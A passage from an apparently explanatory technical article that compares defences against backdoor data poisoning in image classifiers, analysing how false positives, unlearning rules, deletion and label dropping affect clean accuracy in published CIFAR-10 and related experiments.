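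If this reading is right, the 0.71-point drop in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 is roughly a fair measurement, and the comparisons under attack make the defence look better than it is. Averaged over ten attacks, Anti-Backdoor Learning scored 84.76%, about one point above the undefended models' 83.55% but more than four points below the clean model. If the clean model was trained without augmentation, the 0.71-point figure is too low, because augmentation would have offset some of the damage.

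False positives were not the main cause of lost accuracy in either run. Accuracy was 86.11% against BadNets at a 10% poison rate, where the isolated set was probably entirely poisoned, since Li and colleagues measured 100% precision at the same settings. On clean data, with 500 false positives, it was 88.41%.

### Isolating more than 1%

Li and colleagues also varied the isolation rate from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10, against the six classic attacks. They found that higher rates reduced attack success further but lowered clean accuracy, and concluded that rates below 5% work reasonably well. They attribute the lost accuracy to the larger number of images the network has to unlearn.

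The paper doesn't report precision for these runs. The table shows the precision a perfect ranking would give if the poison rate were the paper's usual 10%, and the weight of each isolated image in the unlearning loss.

| Isolation rate | Isolated images | Fewest clean images among them | Weight of an isolated image relative to a remaining one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0 | 99 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0 | 19 |
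| 10% | 5,000 | 0 | 9 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4 |

When 10% of the training images are poisoned, flagging 20% of the training set makes at least 11% of the clean images false positives, even if the ranking is perfect. When less than 10% is flagged, a perfect ranking would produce no false positives, so any accuracy lost there came from ranking errors or from unlearning the poisoned images.

The last column shows that each wrongly isolated image has far less weight at 20% than at 1%, so greater weight per image can't explain the larger accuracy drop. But a larger isolated set includes clean images with higher losses. The push away from the label is 0.01 for an image with a loss of 0.01 and 0.39 for one with a loss of 0.5, so unlearning would affect the higher-loss images from the first update.

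### False positive rate and lost accuracy, attack by attack

Chen and colleagues published both figures for Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They trained the attacked models with crops and flips, so their baseline is fairer than the 2021 one. The counts of clean images are based on an assumed poisoning rate of 5%.

| Attack | False positive rate | Clean images isolated | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, Anti-Backdoor Learning | Points lost |
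|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.49% | 233 | 93.62% | 91.40% | 2.22 |
| Blend | 0.64% | 304 | 94.00% | 91.90% | 2.10 |
| Refool | 0.65% | 309 | 94.81% | 82.17% | 12.64 |
| BadNets | 0.68% | 323 | 93.58% | 92.48% | 1.10 |
| Dynamic | 1.42% | 675 | 93.51% | 93.45% | 0.06 |
| CL | 1.44% | 684 | 94.84% | 87.60% | 7.24 |
| Trojan | 2.18% | 1,036 | 93.53% | 92.46% | 1.07 |

The false positive rate doesn't predict how much accuracy drops. Refool and BadNets had nearly equal rates, but accuracy dropped over eleven points more with Refool. Dynamic and CL also had similar rates, but accuracy barely dropped with one and dropped seven points with the other. The rank correlation between false positive rate and accuracy drop is −0.39, so attacks with more false positives tended to have slightly smaller drops, although seven attacks are too few to read much into that.

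Refool's accuracy drop is far too large to come from missing data. It amounts to 1,264 of the 10,000 test images, or about four for every clean training image in the isolated set. The damage must also have spread beyond the target class, aeroplane, because only 1,000 test images are aeroplanes and a network that never predicted that class would lose at most ten points.

There are two reasons for caution. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the accuracy figures and the false positive rates come from the same isolated sets. Accuracy can also vary a lot from run to run. In the experiments by Alex and colleagues, one undefended network scored 87.57% with only 25 poisoned images in its training data, while the other six, each trained on a dataset with a different attack, all scored above 92%. Variation of that size could explain the smaller differences in the table, but probably not the one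 for Refool.

### Unlearning that stops

Chen and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on excessive unlearning. Their own defence, PIPD, therefore unlearns an image only while the network still gives the image's dataset label:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}_c}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}_b}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x)=y)\,\ell(x,y)\big]$$

D̂_b is the isolated set, D̂_c is everything else, and f(x) is the network's prediction for image x. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when that prediction matches the label and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of unlearning.

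Suppose the isolated set contains a clean image of a frog, and the network gives "frog" a probability of 99%. Both rules lower that probability. The selective rule drops the image from the loss once another class overtakes "frog", which with ten classes happens somewhere between 50% and 10%, at a loss between 0.69 and 2.3. Anti-Backdoor Learning continues past 1%, a loss of 4.6, and pushes harder as the probability falls. If ordinary training later restores the answer "frog", the selective rule starts again, so the image stays near the decision boundary. This limits the harm from a false positive but doesn't eliminate it.

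To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues applied the two rules to the same isolation results and changed nothing else. Both rules lowered attack success, but clean accuracy stayed high with the selective rule and fell sharply with the rule from Anti-Backdoor Learning.

This is good evidence that the unlearning rule matters. The paper doesn't specify which method produced the shared isolation results, but it was probably PIPD, whose false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 0% for every attack measured except Refool. If so, the older rule reduced accuracy even though the isolated set contained almost no clean images. Some of the losses in the table above would then come from unlearning poisoned images for too long, not from false positives.

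The experiment used the same set throughout, so it doesn't show how much a false positive lowers accuracy under either rule. The closest comparison is on the Refool attack, where PIPD had a false positive rate of 0.42%, about 200 clean images, and lost 0.02 points of accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated about 309 clean images and lost 12.64 points.

Excessive unlearning also doesn't fully explain the pattern. If the schedule was the same for every attack, it should have been excessive for Dynamic too, but accuracy fell only 0.06 points there. The type of trigger may explain part of the difference. Refool's reflections look like ordinary photographic content, so unlearning them, like unlearning CL's real aeroplanes, could weaken features that the network needs. Accuracy fell 9.52 points for WaNet, which warps the whole image, but only about two points each for Blend and SIG, which also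 change the whole image. Chen and colleagues give no false positive rate for WaNet.

Too little unlearning can preserve accuracy but leave the attack working. In the appendix to their ASD paper, Gao, Bai and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning with only five epochs of unlearning and searched for the best loss threshold for each attack. On VGGFace2, a 30-class set of face photographs, average accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 91.4% for undefended models, but the attacks still succeeded 50.3% of the time on average. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure stopped two further attacks, with success rates of 1.2% and 2.7%, but lowered accuracy by 5.1 and 7.9 points. High accuracy after a defence is therefore weak evidence that its isolated set was good, since the defence may have done very little.

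### What happens as false positives increase

The defence in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* similarly stops unlearning an image once the network no longer predicts the image's label. The ablation study tested the defence with fewer known-clean images against the patch attack on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate.

| Known-clean images | False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy |
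|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | about 950 | 92% |
| 60 | 4% | about 1,900 | 91% |
| 30 | 6% | about 2,850 | 89% |
| 10 | 7% | about 3,325 | 87% |

Recall stayed at 99% and attack success at 1% throughout, so the extra false positives did not improve protection. Accuracy fell by about one point for each point increase in the false positive rate. Guo and colleagues conclude that unlearning clean images interferes with the normal task.

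That is probably right, but the test changed more than the false positive rate. With only one known-clean image per class, the defence's early training and class prototypes would get worse too. A second test avoided this problem by keeping the 100 clean images and instead lowering the share of training images that receive full weight from 90% to zero. The false positive rate rose from 2% to 11%, and accuracy dropped again.

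The most extreme case came from removing the adjustment that stops the defence from assigning every image to one class. The false positive rate reached 88% and accuracy fell to 16%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues suspect that the network then trained on only one class, so unlearning was probably not the main cause of the low accuracy.

### Deleting the isolated images

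Deletion lowers accuracy far less per image, as the figures from Alex and colleagues show. The "one attack" figures in the table are averages over separate runs with one attack each, and the two defences listed just before BaDLoss differ only in how they choose which images to delete.

| Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, seven attacks | GTSRB, one attack | GTSRB, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
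| No defence | 91.89% | 91.76% | 97.63% | 97.09% |
| Lowest-loss 15% deleted | 91.14% | 90.73% | 96.28% | 97.13% |
| 15% deleted by spectral signatures | 91.13% | 90.82% | 97.17% | 96.56% |
| 40% deleted by BaDLoss | 85.05% | 88.43% | 94.65% | 94.75% |

Deleting 15% of CIFAR-10 removes 7,500 images, and no single attack poisoned more than 1,500, so at least 6,000 of the deleted images were clean. Accuracy fell by 0.75 points, or by 1.4 points without the Narcissus runs, where the undefended network did unusually badly. Both drops are much smaller than the 12.64 points lost under Refool, when the isolated set contained 309 clean images.

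The choice of images made little difference at 15%. The loss ranking and spectral signatures gave almost identical accuracy on CIFAR-10.

BaDLoss deletes 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and loses much more accuracy. Alex and colleagues explain the drop to 85.05% by saying that deleting 40% of the training set is too much when only one attack is present. This can't be the whole explanation, because the defence keeps 30,000 images whether it faces one attack or several, and nearly all of those are clean if it removes the poison. The number of clean training images is therefore about the same in both settings, yet accuracy differs by 3.4 points. The difference must come from which clean images BaDLoss deletes, or from chance. BaDLoss also flags slowly learned images, so it may remove hard ones that are useful for training.

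Average accuracy can also hide damage to small classes. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may delete more images from these classes, because the network's losses on them are less stable. Unlearning could hurt them too. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the 1.46 points lost on clean GTSRB could come from a few extra mistakes in every class or from total failure on two or three of the smallest.

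### Dropping the labels

In the same tests by Chen and colleagues, two defences isolate about half of the data and still lose less accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Anti-Backdoor Learning. Accuracy is averaged over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and four on a 30-class ImageNet subset, and the false positive rates cover seven CIFAR-10 attacks.

| Defence | Treatment of isolated images | False positive rate | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet subset |
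|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 94.04% | 86.28% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | unlearn | 1.07% | 89.41% | 83.95% |
| DBD | drop the label | 48.92% | 91.45% | 83.19% |
| ASD | drop the label | 47.70% | 93.01% | 84.70% |
| PIPD | unlearn until forgotten | 0.06% | 94.50% | 85.87% |

To calculate the false positive rates for DBD and ASD, Chen and colleagues counted every image that had lost its label as "poisoned". A defence that removes the labels from half of a dataset with 5% poison must have a false positive rate of at least (50% − 5%) / 95%, or 47.4%. ASD's average is only 0.3 percentage points above that minimum, so nearly all of its false positives come from its fixed 50% split.

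Gao and colleagues drop labels because unlearning poisoned images can destroy useful information about their content. Their defence uses MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that averages the network's predictions on several altered copies of each unlabelled image, then sharpens the average. In their setup, sharpening means squaring each probability and rescaling. For example, an average of 60% frog, 30% deer and 10% cat becomes 78% frog, 20% deer and 2% cat. The network then trains towards the sharpened prediction.

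A clean frog image that loses its label therefore still teaches the network about frogs, as long as the network predicts the right label for it. A poisoned frog image loses the label "aeroplane", and a network without the backdoor should predict "frog" for it too. Removing the label from a clean image by mistake makes that image's label a little less certain, whereas unlearning the image would teach the network something false.

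Removing a clean image's label hurts accuracy more when the network can't yet guess that label. ASD leaves high-loss images unlabelled, and these include both poisoned images and hard clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that this left accuracy lower than normal training did. To close the gap, they copy the network and train the copy with labels on the whole dataset for one epoch. The loss on poisoned images drops almost to zero, because the trigger is easy to learn, but it falls much less on hard clean images. For the last 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, the labelled half consists of the images whose loss fell least.

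In an invented example, an extra epoch might lower a poisoned image's loss from 8.0 to 0.1 and a hard clean image's loss from 6.0 to 5.0. Their losses before that epoch are too close to separate them reliably, but the reductions of 7.9 and 1.0 are far apart.

Dropping labels can substantially reduce accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, DBD's average accuracy was lower than Anti-Backdoor Learning's. In the supplement, Gao and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 against an attack that gives each image its own trigger, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 83.2%. ASD reached 92.4% against the same attack.

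Both defences also take longer to run. Guo and colleagues timed ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at 3.8 hours, Anti-Backdoor Learning at 4.6, ASD at 8.4 and DBD at 9.2. DBD is slowest because it first trains the network for 1,000 epochs without labels.
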